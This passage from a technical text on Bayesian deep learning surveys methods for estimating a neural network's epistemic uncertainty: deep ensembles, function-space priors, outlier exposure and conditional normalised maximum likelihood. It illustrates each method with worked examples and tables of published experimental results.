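A Gaussian around one MAP estimate leaves out other weight settings that fit the data equally well. Deep ensembles, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017, cover some of them. The method trains the same network several times by maximum likelihood, each time from a different random start, and averages the predicted probabilities. Disagreement between the networks serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. If three networks give a 99% chance of rain on an unusual morning and two give 1%, the average is about 60%, even though each network is overconfident.

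This works only if the members disagree. By the ReLU theorem, each member's forecast tends to 0 or 1 as an input grows, so the average of five forecasts tends to a multiple of 0.2. If all five tend to the same value, the average also tends to certainty.

*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) argues that ensembles are exactly Bayesian if the prior can be learned, although many researchers regard them as a useful trick with no Bayesian justification. Empirical Bayes means choosing the prior by maximising the marginal likelihood, as people often do for the parameters of a kernel. The marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over the prior. If the prior can be any distribution over the weights, this average is highest when the prior puts all its probability on weight settings that maximise the likelihood. An ensemble of M such settings,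 each with probability 1/M, is a prior of this kind. Because the settings all have the same likelihood, Bayes's rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. The posterior is therefore the ensemble itself, and averaging its members' predictions is exact Bayesian prediction.

The argument is correct, but a prior concentrated on a single maximum-likelihood network is also optimal by this standard, so the result can't explain why five networks would give better uncertainty than one. In the warning-light example, every prior with q₀ = 0.7 is optimal, including one that is certain of q₁ = 0.99. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues accept that the marginal likelihood doesn't determine which optimal prior is best for uncertainty, and suggest that more diverse ones might do better. They also concede that optimal priors may be too strong, since they make Bayesian updating trivial. The argument also assumes that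 some weight setting attains the maximum likelihood. Where a classifier can separate the classes perfectly, the likelihood may keep rising as the weights grow, as it did with the two mornings of humidity data.

Wilson and Izmailov instead defend ensembles by keeping the prior fixed and treating the trained networks as approximate samples from the posterior, which often has most of its mass near good solutions. Whether the samples are spread widely enough then depends on the random starts and the training procedure.

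### A random function in each member

Weight decay can remove the disagreement within an ensemble, as in the warning light example. Without weight decay, the members keep their different starting values of b, the weight on the light, so their forecasts differ for mornings with the light on. With weight decay, they all forecast 70% for those mornings, and the ensemble shows no epistemic uncertainty about a situation absent from its training data.

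*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes a similar problem with agents that learn from rewards. A common way to make ensemble members differ is the bootstrap, which trains each one on a random resample of the data. But if an agent has received no rewards, every resample contains only zero rewards. All the members may then predict zero even in places the agent has never visited, so the agent has no reason to explore.

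One solution is to build a prior into each ensemble member. Member k predicts with the sum fₖ + pₖ, where pₖ is a network with fixed random weights and fₖ is an ordinary network trained so that the sum fits a perturbed copy of the data. The perturbation can be resampling or noise added to the outputs. Where there are data, fₖ compensates for pₖ and the members agree. Elsewhere the random functions can keep their predictions different, although the result also depends on how each fₖ generalises.

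For a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, Osband and colleagues prove that this procedure draws exact samples from the posterior. The simplest case has one unknown weight w, with prior mean zero and variance one, and one reading y of it with noise variance one. Draw w̃ from the prior, and draw ỹ from a Gaussian with mean y and variance one. Then find the correction u that minimises

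(ỹ − w̃ − u)² + u²

The solution is u = (ỹ − w̃)/2, so the member's weight is w̃ + u = (ỹ + w̃)/2. Over many members, this weight has mean y/2 and variance (1 + 1)/4 = ½, which are the posterior mean and variance. Half the variance comes from the noise added to the reading and half from the random prior draw. If both were removed, every member would have weight y/2 and the ensemble would show no disagreement.

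The general proof is similar. With inputs in the rows of X, noise variance σ² and prior variance τ², the inverse of the posterior covariance is A = XᵀX/σ² + I/τ². Each member's weights equal A⁻¹ times a random vector. That vector also has covariance A, because the perturbed outputs contribute XᵀX/σ² and the prior draw contributes I/τ². The weights therefore have covariance A⁻¹AA⁻¹ = A⁻¹, which is the posterior covariance. In any direction that the data don't constrain, each member keeps the value from its prior draw, so the full prior variance remains.

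This guarantee does not extend to nonlinear networks, and Osband and colleagues present the linear result as a sanity check. Many people use dropout, which randomly switches off units, to approximate a posterior with little compute, but it fails a similar check. Osband and colleagues prove that duplicating the whole dataset leaves dropout's spread unchanged, whereas a posterior should narrow.

An alternative is to pull each ensemble member's weights towards a random draw. For linear models, this is equivalent to adding a random function, but in experiments with agents, adding the function worked significantly better. One suggested reason, which may explain part of the difference, is that a network has far more weights than outputs, so it makes more sense to impose a prior on the outputs. Starting weights also affect how well a network trains, and with a separate random function they don't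 also have to serve as the prior.

### Directions the data leave free

A null-space posterior is defined to keep the prior variance in weight directions that the training data don't constrain. Modern networks often have more weights than training examples, so many changes to the weights leave every training prediction the same, at least to first order. If J is the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights at the training inputs, these are the small changes Δ for which JΔ = 0, and they form the null space of J. The null-space posterior is a Gaussian centred at or very near the trained weights, with the prior variance τ² along each direction in the null space and zero variance in directions orthogonal to it.

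At a new input with gradient g, the variance is

v = τ²‖g₀‖²

where g₀ is the part of g that lies in the null space. If g is a combination of the training gradients, v is zero. For the line prior with τ² = 1 and one reading at x = 0, the data determine the intercept and leave the slope free, so v = x². This is the earlier posterior variance, x² + 0.0099, with the noise removed. In general, v is what the Gaussian-process formula gives for the kernel τ²g(x)ᵀg(x′) with no noise. The null-space posterior is therefore exact for a network that one has replaced by its first-order approximation, if the training outputs contain no noise.

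A second reading at another point on the line would remove the last free direction and make v zero everywhere. Removing every free direction in a network is harder. A network with a million weights, trained on 50,000 images with ten outputs each, still has at least 500,000 free directions.

The full Laplace covariance (H + I/τ²)⁻¹ also keeps variance τ² in directions where the curvature is zero, but for a million weights it has 10¹² entries. Many people therefore keep only the diagonal of H, which can understate the variance in directions that the data don't constrain. Suppose a rain model's logit is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are readings from two sensors that always agreed in training. The data determine the sum of the weights but not their difference. With τ² = 1 and a curvature of 100 for each weight, the full approximation gives the logit a variance of 2 when the sensors read 1 and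 −1. The diagonal approximation gives 0.02, because it uses only the curvature for each weight with the other held fixed.

Null-space methods avoid storing the large matrix. One method starts with a random change to the weights and removes the part that would affect the predictions for one batch of training examples. It repeats this for each batch, cycling through them until almost nothing is left to remove. The result is a sample from the posterior. Another method stores a compressed record of the directions with the highest curvature and treats all the others as free. This approximation is reasonable because the curvature of trained networks is concentrated in relatively few directions, but it assigns the full prior variance to directions that the data constrain only weakly.

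The value of τ² still has to be set. Doubling it doubles v at every input, which changes the predicted probabilities but not the ranking of inputs by uncertainty. If a logit has mean 4 and the free directions give it a variance of 10τ², the predicted probability is 86% for τ² = 1 and 65% for τ² = 10, although the predictions on the training data are the same in both cases.

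## The case for placing the prior on the functions a network computes

Few people could say which value of τ² expresses their beliefs about the weather. What a prior on weights implies for the forecasts depends on the architecture. Take a rain model with 100 ReLU units in each hidden layer, no biases, and an independent standard Gaussian prior on every weight. A ReLU halves the average square of a Gaussian signal centred on zero, and the next layer adds up 100 such signals with random weights. Each hidden layer therefore multiplies the variance of the logit by 50. At a humidity reading of x = 1, the prior implies roughly the following:

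| Hidden layers | Standard deviation of the logit | Share of forecasts below 1% or above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 52% |
| 2 | 50 | 93% |
| 3 | 354 | 99% |

A prior that looks neutral on the weights thus amounts to a strong belief that rain is nearly always either certain or impossible. Dividing the weight variance τ² by the width, as Neal did, stops the output variance from growing with the width. But no value of τ² will produce functions that repeat every year. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, call it "fiendishly difficult" to find weight priors that make sense as beliefs about predictions.

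The proposed alternative is to place the prior on the network's outputs, usually as a Gaussian process with a chosen kernel, and use the network to represent the posterior. The network can then train on small batches of data, which avoids the computation needed for exact Gaussian-process prediction, which grows with the cube of the number of training points.

### Matching a network to a Gaussian process

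Variational inference approximates a posterior by the closest member of a manageable family of distributions. For a network, the family usually gives each weight its own independent Gaussian. If q is a member of the family and p is the prior, training maximises

E_q[log p(D|f)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the log likelihood averaged over functions drawn from q, and the second penalises q for departing from the prior. This objective equals log p(D) minus the KL divergence from q to the posterior, so raising the objective brings q closer to the posterior.

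Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, keep this objective but treat q and p as distributions over functions. Here q is the distribution of the function the network computes when its weights are drawn from their Gaussians, and the prior p can be any Gaussian process. They prove that the divergence between two distributions over functions is the supremum (roughly, the largest value), over all finite sets of inputs, of the divergence between the distributions of function values at those inputs. In practice, they compute the penalty at one finite set of inputs, called a measurement set, per training step. These inputs need no labels, because the penalty depends only on the network's outputs and the prior.

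Sun and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 20 noisy readings of the curve 2 sin(4x), all at inputs between −2 and 2. With a prior that combined periodic and squared-exponential kernels, the network continued the wave beyond the data, much as the exact Gaussian process did, though with slightly too little uncertainty. A ReLU network has no built-in tendency towards periodic functions, so the extrapolation must have come from the prior. A network with an ordinary weight prior couldn't fit the readings until its penalty was cut to a thousandth of its usual weight, and then it extrapolated badly.

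A prior stated on functions also does not depend on the network's size. Sun and colleagues tested this with agents that choose among actions with uncertain rewards. They measured the reward each method missed as a percentage of what random choice would miss. Going from 50 to 500 hidden units raised this percentage from 53 to 66 with a weight prior, but left it at about 41 or 42 with a function-space prior. Dropout also scored 42, so the result is stronger evidence against this particular weight-space method than for functional priors over every alternative.

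### Where the prior acts

A prior over functions is defined at every input, but training enforces it only at the measurement points. In the warning-light example, let f₀ and f₁ be the logits for mornings with the light off and on, with independent Gaussian priors. If the measurement set includes a morning with the light on, the objective penalises any difference between the network's distribution for f₁ and its prior. Since no training data has the light on, the best distribution for f₁ is the prior. If the measurement set contains only mornings with the light off, the penalty doesn't involve f₁, and the forecast for mornings with the light on is as arbitrary as under maximum likelihood.

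Because the true divergence is a supremum over measurement sets, Sun and colleagues tried searching for the set with the largest penalty, but found that this generalised poorly. The posterior differs most from the prior where there are data, so the search tends to pick points near the training inputs, and nothing then makes the network follow the prior further from the data. They instead combined training inputs with random points from the region where they wanted predictions.

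In most of their regression experiments, this region was a box that extended beyond the training data on each side by half the data's range. For humidity readings between 0 and 1, the box would run from −0.5 to 1.5, so the prior would never act directly at x = 5.

The box is also twice as wide as the range of the training data in every dimension. The Boston house-price data have 13 inputs, so the box has 2¹³ = 8,192 times the volume of the region that the data span. Each training step used 20 training examples and five random points from the box. Of the roughly 230,000 random points drawn over the whole run, only about 28 would fall within the training range. An unusual combination of ordinary input values could therefore be far from every measurement point, and the network's uncertainty there would depend on how it generalised from those points.

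### An infinite penalty

KL(q ‖ p) is infinite if q gives positive probability to a set of functions that has probability zero under p. Suppose the model is a straight line with a random slope and intercept, and the prior is the squared-exponential process with s = 1 and ℓ = 1. Every line satisfies

f(0) − 2f(1) + f(2) = 0

Under the Gaussian process, the left-hand side is a Gaussian variable with mean zero and standard deviation 1.19, so the probability that it equals zero is zero. The divergence at any two inputs is finite, but adding a third makes it infinite.

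Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) prove in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* that the divergence between a neural network's distribution over functions and a non-degenerate Gaussian process is also infinite, in both directions. A network with P weights has only P numbers to vary, so its possible outputs at more than P inputs form a surface with no volume, and the Gaussian process gives that surface probability zero. The proof covers networks with ReLU and most other common activation functions. The divergence is also infinite between two ReLU networks with one hidden layer if their widths differ and the weights have ordinary continuous distributions.

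Burt and colleagues note that some models with finitely many parameters still approximate Gaussian processes very well. The KL divergence is too strict a measure here, because it is infinite even when an exact constraint is violated only slightly. Adding independent noise of variance ε to every function value makes the divergence finite. For the line and the process at inputs 0, 1 and 2, the divergence is then at least 1.1 if ε is 0.01, 3.4 if ε is 0.0001, and 10.3 if ε is 10⁻¹⁰.

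Sun and colleagues had recognised that the divergence might be infinite. They used finite measurement sets and added noise to the outputs when the prior was a Gaussian process. But a finite set generally understates the divergence, even when the true value is finite. Burt and colleagues tested this on Bayesian linear regression, where they could compute the exact posterior. Resampling the measurement set at every step worked better than keeping one set throughout, but every version overfitted to some extent.

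### Giving the prior and posterior the same architecture

Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023) keep the divergence finite in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* by giving up the Gaussian-process prior. They define both the prior and the approximate posterior as distributions over the weights of the same network. Passing two distributions through the same function can't make them easier to tell apart, so the divergence between the resulting distributions over functions is at most the divergence between the weight distributions, which is finite.

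Rudner and colleagues estimate the divergence with the same first-order approximation as the Laplace method, but centre it on the mean weights. This makes the outputs at any set of inputs jointly Gaussian, so the divergence has a simple formula. At each training step, they draw several sets of unlabelled inputs, called context points, and apply the penalty at the set with the largest divergence.

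The experiments used a prior with high uncertainty at the context points, which were either random monochrome images or images from a related dataset. The related images were CIFAR-100 photographs for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and Japanese characters for networks trained on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | Fashion-MNIST against digits |
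|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 94.7% | 87.0% |
| Function-space prior, monochrome images | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Function-space prior, related dataset | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 98.0% | 89.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the prior made almost no difference until it was applied to photographs. The related datasets contained neither house numbers nor digits, but they probably resembled them much more than monochrome images do. Much of the gain therefore depends on knowing roughly which unfamiliar inputs will appear. The deep ensemble did equally well on CIFAR-10 without that knowledge, but much worse on Fashion-MNIST.

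In *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, Cinquin and Bamler (2024) object that this method still specifies its prior through the weights. The method compares distributions over functions, but someone who believes that temperatures repeat every year cannot directly encode that belief in the prior.

### Penalising implausible functions

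One way to bring the Gaussian process back is to use it to reshape the weight prior. Rudner and another group of co-authors proposed this in 2023 under the name function-space empirical Bayes. The idea is to multiply an ordinary weight prior p(θ) by a factor that is small if the outputs at a set of context points C would be improbable under a Gaussian process. With mean zero and kernel matrix K at those points, the new prior is

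p(θ) exp(−½ f(C)ᵀK⁻¹f(C))

up to a constant. This is still a distribution over the weights of one network, so the infinite divergence doesn't arise. In training, the exponent acts as a penalty on implausible outputs, alongside the usual weight decay.

Lee, Koo and Kim (2026), in *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction*, use a penalty of this form to predict the paths of ships around New York harbour. Their network computes how a ship's position, speed and course are changing, and the penalty favours smooth changes. They evaluate the penalty at typical states from the training data or near turns and decelerations. This suits smoothing ordinary manoeuvres, but the prior has little direct effect on predictions for a ship that behaves unlike any in the records.

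FSP-Laplace (Cinquin and other co-authors, 2024) combines such a penalty with the Laplace approximation. It first trains the network with the Gaussian-process penalty in place of weight decay. It then approximates the posterior by a Gaussian around the trained weights, with the curvature of the penalty replacing I/τ². The method only requires a measure of how implausible a single function is, so it never computes the problematic divergence between two distributions. *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) includes the method in a software library and plots its predictions for a noisy sine wave with two kernels, but reports no scores for it.

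Such a penalty can still produce false certainty if the model is too simple for the prior. Suppose the logit is f(x) = wx and the Gaussian process again has s = 1 and ℓ = 1. A context point at x = 1 adds w²/2 to the penalty, which is equivalent to giving w a prior variance of 1. A context point at x = 10 adds 100w²/2, which corresponds to a variance of 0.01. With both points, the variance is 1/101, so the logit has a standard deviation of about 1 at x = 10, matching the Gaussian process, but only about 0.1 at x = 1. No distribution over w could match the prior at both inputs, and adding context points can only shrink the variance of w further.

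A large network can match the prior at many more inputs than a small one. In Cinquin and Bamler's method, small ReLU networks similarly lost their uncertainty when the prior favoured rough functions. Smaller networks worked with most standard kernels if their activations were smooth.

### A regularised divergence and its results

Cinquin and Bamler keep the variational objective but replace the KL divergence with a regularised version. This version adds a small constant γ to the variances of both distributions, much like the added noise in the line example. It is finite for any two reasonably well-behaved Gaussian processes. They estimate it from randomly drawn measurement points, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of points. Like Rudner and colleagues, they use a first-order approximation of the network.

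The penalty then depends on γ, which doesn't represent a belief. This is harmless in the line example because the part of the penalty that grows without limit as ε shrinks is the same for every distribution over lines, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Something similar may explain why Cinquin and Bamler's results hardly changed over a wide range of γ. But if γ is too large, the prior loses its influence.

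They tested how accurately each method's epistemic uncertainty separated out-of-distribution inputs from familiar ones. The table covers the five datasets for which they could also compute the exact Gaussian process, their gold standard.

| Dataset | Exact Gaussian process | Regularised divergence | Sun and colleagues' method | Rudner and colleagues' method | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
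| House prices | 95.2% | 89.3% | 59.4% | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Concrete strength | 93.3% | 65.6% | 58.3% | 51.1% | 57.8% |
| Building energy | 99.8% | 99.7% | 69.6% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Wine quality | 78.7% | 66.5% | 51.7% | 54.9% | 53.1% |
| Yacht drag | 78.7% | 61.6% | 60.4% | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Training with the regularised divergence was the best or joint best of the four network methods on every dataset except the yachts. The resulting networks were much worse than the exact process at recognising unfamiliar inputs, particularly for concrete, but on familiar test data they had a clearly higher log likelihood on three of the five datasets. The network's own assumptions seem to have improved predictions near the data and made them worse further away.

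Those assumptions can also hurt when the kernel expresses real knowledge. In another test, Cinquin and Bamler predicted ocean currents in the Gulf of Mexico from 20 velocity readings, using a kernel based on fluid physics. The exact Gaussian process scored best, with a test log likelihood of −0.5, against −6.6 for their method and −22.7 for Rudner and colleagues' method. The exact process also takes almost no computation with so few readings, so there was little reason to use a network.

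The choice of measurement points again made a large difference for images. For networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, using images of Japanese characters instead of random points raised the accuracy of detecting unfamiliar images from 85% to 99.7%. But the expected calibration error on ordinary test images rose from 0.020 to 0.042. High uncertainty near the training images can extend to the test images.

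### Noisy inputs and preserved distances

Noise contrastive priors, introduced by Danijar Hafner and colleagues in 2018, need neither a kernel nor a second dataset. Training adds random noise to each input and asks the network for a wide distribution over outputs there. If the prior at a noisy input has a standard deviation of 1 and the network's distribution has the same mean but a standard deviation of t, the penalty is

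½(t² − 1) − log t

This is 1.8 for t = 0.1 and zero for t = 1. The amount of noise determines how far from the data the penalty applies. Sun and colleagues consider this kind of prior too simple to support extrapolation. It can specify high uncertainty at each noisy input, but it can't encode the belief that temperatures a year apart should be similar.

In 2020, Jeremiah Liu and colleagues replaced the last layer of a network with an approximate Gaussian process on the features that the earlier layers compute. The uncertainty then rises when an input's features are far from those of the training examples. This works only if unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features, and the overlap Pearce and colleagues described shows that they often don't.

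To reduce this overlap, Liu and colleagues limit the size of the weight matrices in a residual network, in which each block computes h(x) = x + g(x). If g changes by at most c times the distance between two inputs, and c is below 1, then

(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖

Two different inputs can't end up with the same features, but the lower bound on the distance between their features weakens with depth. With c = 0.5, ten blocks could shrink the distance between two inputs by a factor of about 1,000. Distance between pixel values is also a poor measure of unfamiliarity, because shifting a photograph slightly can change many pixels without changing what it shows.

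### Learning the activation function

We can also design the network so that an ordinary weight prior implies the desired prior over functions. In Neal's formula for a wide network, changing the activation function of the hidden units changes the kernel. In *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025) start with a target kernel and find a suitable activation.

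They draw 512 functions from the network's prior and 512 from the target Gaussian process, and evaluate both sets at sampled inputs. They then adjust the activation function and the prior variances of the weights to reduce the Wasserstein distance between the two sets. This distance depends on how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, and it remains finite where the KL divergence doesn't. For the combination f(0) − 2f(1) + f(2), the Wasserstein distance between the lines and the Gaussian process is 1.19, which is the combination's standard deviation under the process.

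Learning the activation alone usually didn't match the Gaussian process well, but learning it together with the variances worked much better than learning the variances alone. On a two-dimensional classification task, the resulting posterior was closer to the Gaussian process's than the posterior of a network whose activation other researchers had derived mathematically for the same kernel. The matching uses no labelled data, so one can then compute the posterior with any method for Bayesian neural networks.

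The match is enforced only over the inputs used to learn it. One activation type that Sendera and colleagues tried is piecewise linear, which makes the whole network piecewise linear. Unless that activation is flat at both ends, the prior variance grows quadratically far from those inputs, as it did for the line prior, even if the target process has the same variance everywhere.

### Priors learned from other datasets

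All these methods still need someone to choose a prior. If there are many related datasets, such as weather records from a thousand other cities, one can learn the prior from them instead. A neural process is a network that takes an entire small dataset and a new x as input, and outputs a predictive distribution for y. Training hides some examples in each dataset and minimises the log loss on the hidden examples.

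Log loss is strictly proper, so the best possible network outputs the true distribution of the hidden value given the visible examples. That distribution is the Bayesian prediction under a prior that matches how the training datasets arose. The network learns to map data directly to predictions, without an explicit formula for the prior.

Prior-fitted networks use synthetic datasets for the same purpose. The best known is TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues introduced in 2022. They trained a transformer on a very large number of artificial tables, drawn from a prior that favours simple causal relations between columns. The trained network predicts the missing labels in a new table in a single pass, without further training. The prior doesn't need a tractable formula, as long as a computer program can sample from it.

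But these networks learn by maximum likelihood, with whole datasets as inputs, so the log loss constrains their predictions only for the kinds of dataset that occur in training. Suppose we train one on synthetic coins whose chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and then show it 100 heads in a row. Exact Bayesian inference with this prior gives a 59% chance of another head. That forecast is well defined but poor, because the prior excludes the likely explanation, a coin strongly biased towards heads. The trained network might not match even that forecast, because it has to extrapolate. Each coin in its training set had at most a 0.6¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 10⁻²², of producing such a run.

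There is little direct experimental evidence on this problem. Rochussen and Fortuin report a related weakness in neural processes, which perform poorly when trained on only a few datasets. The same parameters encode the prior and compute the predictions, so restraining an overfitted prior also makes the predictions worse.

Their Bayesian neural network process separates the two. It places an explicit Gaussian prior over a network's weights and learns the prior's means and variances from many datasets. For a new dataset, a second network, the inference network, converts each example into an artificial observation with a noise level for each hidden layer. Each layer's posterior then follows from the exact formula for Bayesian linear regression, given the weights sampled for earlier layers. The training objective combines predictive accuracy on held-out examples with the usual variational objective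 for the visible ones. If there are only a few datasets, one can fix the prior for some layers and learn the rest.

A single weight with prior mean 0 and variance 1 shows how the update works. With no examples, the posterior equals the prior. Suppose there are two examples, each with an input of 1 to this weight. The first produces an artificial observation of 0.8 with noise variance 0.5, and the second produces one of 0.2 with noise variance 2. The posterior precision (one over the variance) is 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 3.5, and the posterior mean is (2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2)/3.5 = 0.49.

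The inference network predicts the noise levels, so the noise level for an example unlike any in the training datasets is an extrapolation. If the network predicts 0.01 where 2 would be appropriate, that one example would reduce the variance of the weight from 1 to about 0.01, and the model would become overconfident even though the update formula is exact.

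## The case for changing the training data or objective instead

Training log loss is computed only on inputs in the training set, so another remedy is to add unfamiliar inputs and penalise confident predictions on them. Advocates point out that this avoids having to choose a kernel or approximate a posterior. The architecture and the prediction step stay the same, and images or text from outside the task are easy to collect.

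### A second loss term

The new objective is

average log loss on the training data + λ × average penalty on unfamiliar inputs

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. In outlier exposure, a method from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, the penalty for a classifier is the cross-entropy between equal class probabilities and the network's prediction. For a rain forecast q, this is −½ log q − ½ log(1 − q), which is 0.69 at q = 50% and 2.31 at 99%. In the warning-light example, penalising forecasts for mornings with the light on makes q₁ = ½ the single best value, whereas the likelihood left q₁ free.

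If the added inputs overlap with real ones, the best prediction is a compromise. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of the real and the added inputs. With K classes, minimising the objective separately at each x gives

p(y|x,θ) = [p_in(x) p(y|x) + λ p_out(x)/K] / [p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)]

Suppose the true chance of rain is 95% and λ = 1. The best forecast is 91% where real inputs are ten times as dense as added ones, 73% where the densities are equal, and 54% where added inputs are ten times as dense. Where both densities are zero, the formula is undefined and the network can predict anything, as before.

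I think the outlier-exposure penalty is effectively a prior. With weight c at one input, the penalty is minus the logarithm of [q(1 − q)]^(c/2), which has the form of a prior on q that peaks at 50%. The trained network is then a MAP estimate, like the networks trained with function-space penalties at context points. The two methods still differ in what they report, because a 50% forecast from outlier exposure doesn't show whether the morning is unfamiliar or is known to have even odds.

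### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues used noise as the unfamiliar inputs so that they did not have to guess which real images would appear later. Their confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) fills half of each training batch with noise images and penalises the logarithm of the highest class probability on them.

A network can have low confidence on a noise image but high confidence on a slightly different one. Adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET) therefore searches within 0.3 per pixel of each noise image for the version on which the network is most confident, and applies the penalty there. The table gives average confidence on image sets that neither method used in training.

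| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 65% | 37% | 24% |
| MNIST | Other handwritten characters | 82% | 79% | 75% |
| SVHN | Classrooms | 72% | 36% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 80% | 33% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 76% | 76% | 76% |

Test error on the original tasks hardly changed. At the confidence threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, the share of house numbers accepted fell from 78% to 15% with CEDA and to 12% with ACET. But training on noise did not improve the results for photographs of other objects. Hein and colleagues note that confidence is harder to reduce when the unfamiliar images are structured like the training images.

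ACET greatly reduced confidence near the noise images. After training with CEDA, a search around these images still found versions with an average confidence of at least 94% on all three colour datasets. After ACET, the average was 10% for SVHN, 11% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100, close to equal probabilities across the classes. With either method, a ReLU network is still linear far from the origin. ACET raised the median factor by which random images must be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence from 8 to 45 for CIFAR-10, but left it at 10 for CIFAR-100.

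### Real images as outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues preferred large, varied collections of real data. For the CIFAR networks, they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of small web images, after removing any that also appear in CIFAR. They fine-tuned trained networks for a few epochs, then tested them on other kinds of outliers. The figures are AUROCs averaged over those test sets.

| Trained on | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
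|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Photographs of places | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| Newsgroup posts | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Film reviews | 61.6% | 89.3% |

The outliers used in training don't have to resemble those encountered later. A house-number classifier trained with natural images as outliers became better at detecting emojis as unfamiliar. Outlier exposure also improved calibration in a test where half the inputs were outliers and every prediction on an outlier counted as wrong. On CIFAR-10, the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 19 percentage points with temperature scaling alone to 9 when outlier exposure was added.

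Hendrycks and colleagues also tried adding noise to training images, but the network memorised the noise pattern without getting better at detecting anything else. Hein and colleagues' results on house numbers show that training on some noise can improve detection of other images, perhaps because they blurred the noise. Real images seem to help more in the harder cases. For CIFAR-10 networks shown CIFAR-100 photographs, training on real images raised the AUROC from 87.9% to 93.3%, while Hein and colleagues' noise left it at about 85%.

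Even training on real outliers can do little to improve detection when the unfamiliar inputs are very similar to the training data. For CIFAR-100 networks shown CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. For the network trained on places, the AUROC rose from 61.5% to 63.1% on scenes from categories absent from its training data.

### An extra class with a guarantee

An extra class for "none of the above", trained on unrelated images, gives no guarantee far from the data by itself, since any class might have the steepest score in a ReLU network's outermost region. Rashid and colleagues change how the network computes the extra score. If G(x) is the vector of last-layer features, the ordinary classes have scores w·G(x) + b, and the extra class has the score

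w′·G(x)² + b′

where the square applies to each feature and every weight in w′ is positive. As the features grow, the squared term eventually exceeds any linear one. Rashid and colleagues prove that no ordinary class can then approach certainty as an input grows, whatever the network that computes the features. For ReLU networks, under a mild condition like the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem, they prove that the extra class eventually has the highest probability in almost every direction.

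The guarantee puts no bound on how far out this happens. Suppose a rain model has one feature g, with scores of 2g for wet, 0 for dry and 0.1g² − 3 for the extra class.

| Feature g | Wet | Extra class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 99.9998% | 0.0002% |
| 20 | 95% | 5% |
| 30 | under 0.0001% | over 99.9999% |

The extra class becomes the most probable at about g = 21, so the forecast at g = 10 is still almost certain. That point depends on w′ and b′, which the network learns from the training outliers. The squared term also doesn't help with unfamiliar images whose features are smaller than usual, the pattern that Kang and colleagues and Pearce and colleagues found.

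Rashid and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this account. The table shows the share of unfamiliar inputs that networks accepted when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images. The "mixed" rows average over six sets of unrelated images and ordinary noise, and the "magnified" rows use random images multiplied by 10,000.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | Plain extra class | Squared extra class |
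|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mixed | 51% | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Magnified | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixed | 77% | 60% | 28% | 26% |
| CIFAR-100 | Magnified | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0% |

On the mixed sets, the benefit came from an extra class with its own training images, and squaring the features made almost no difference. On magnified noise, only the squared version rejected every input in every run.

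### Refitting for each possible answer

Conditional normalised maximum likelihood changes how the model makes a prediction and needs no unfamiliar examples. *Training on test inputs with amortized conditional normalized maximum likelihood* (Zhou, 2020) explains it with a classifier that has seen only sedans and large buses and must now classify a limousine. A classifier that learned to use length would confidently answer "bus", and one that learned to use height would confidently answer "sedan". Both classifiers fit the training data, so neither answer deserves much confidence.

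The method adds the new input to the training set with one possible label, refits the model by maximum likelihood, and records the probability that the refitted model gives to that label. It does the same for every other label. Writing θ̂_y for the parameters after refitting with label y, the prediction is

p(y|x) = p(y|x, θ̂_y) / Σ p(y′|x, θ̂_y′)

where the sum runs over all labels y′.

Zhou and Levine (2020), in *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood*, explain that this forecast is optimal in the sense that it has the smallest worst-case regret. The regret for a label is the extra log loss of the forecast compared with the model refitted to that label. Dividing by the sum makes the regret equal for every label. Any other forecast gives some label a lower probability, and therefore a higher regret.

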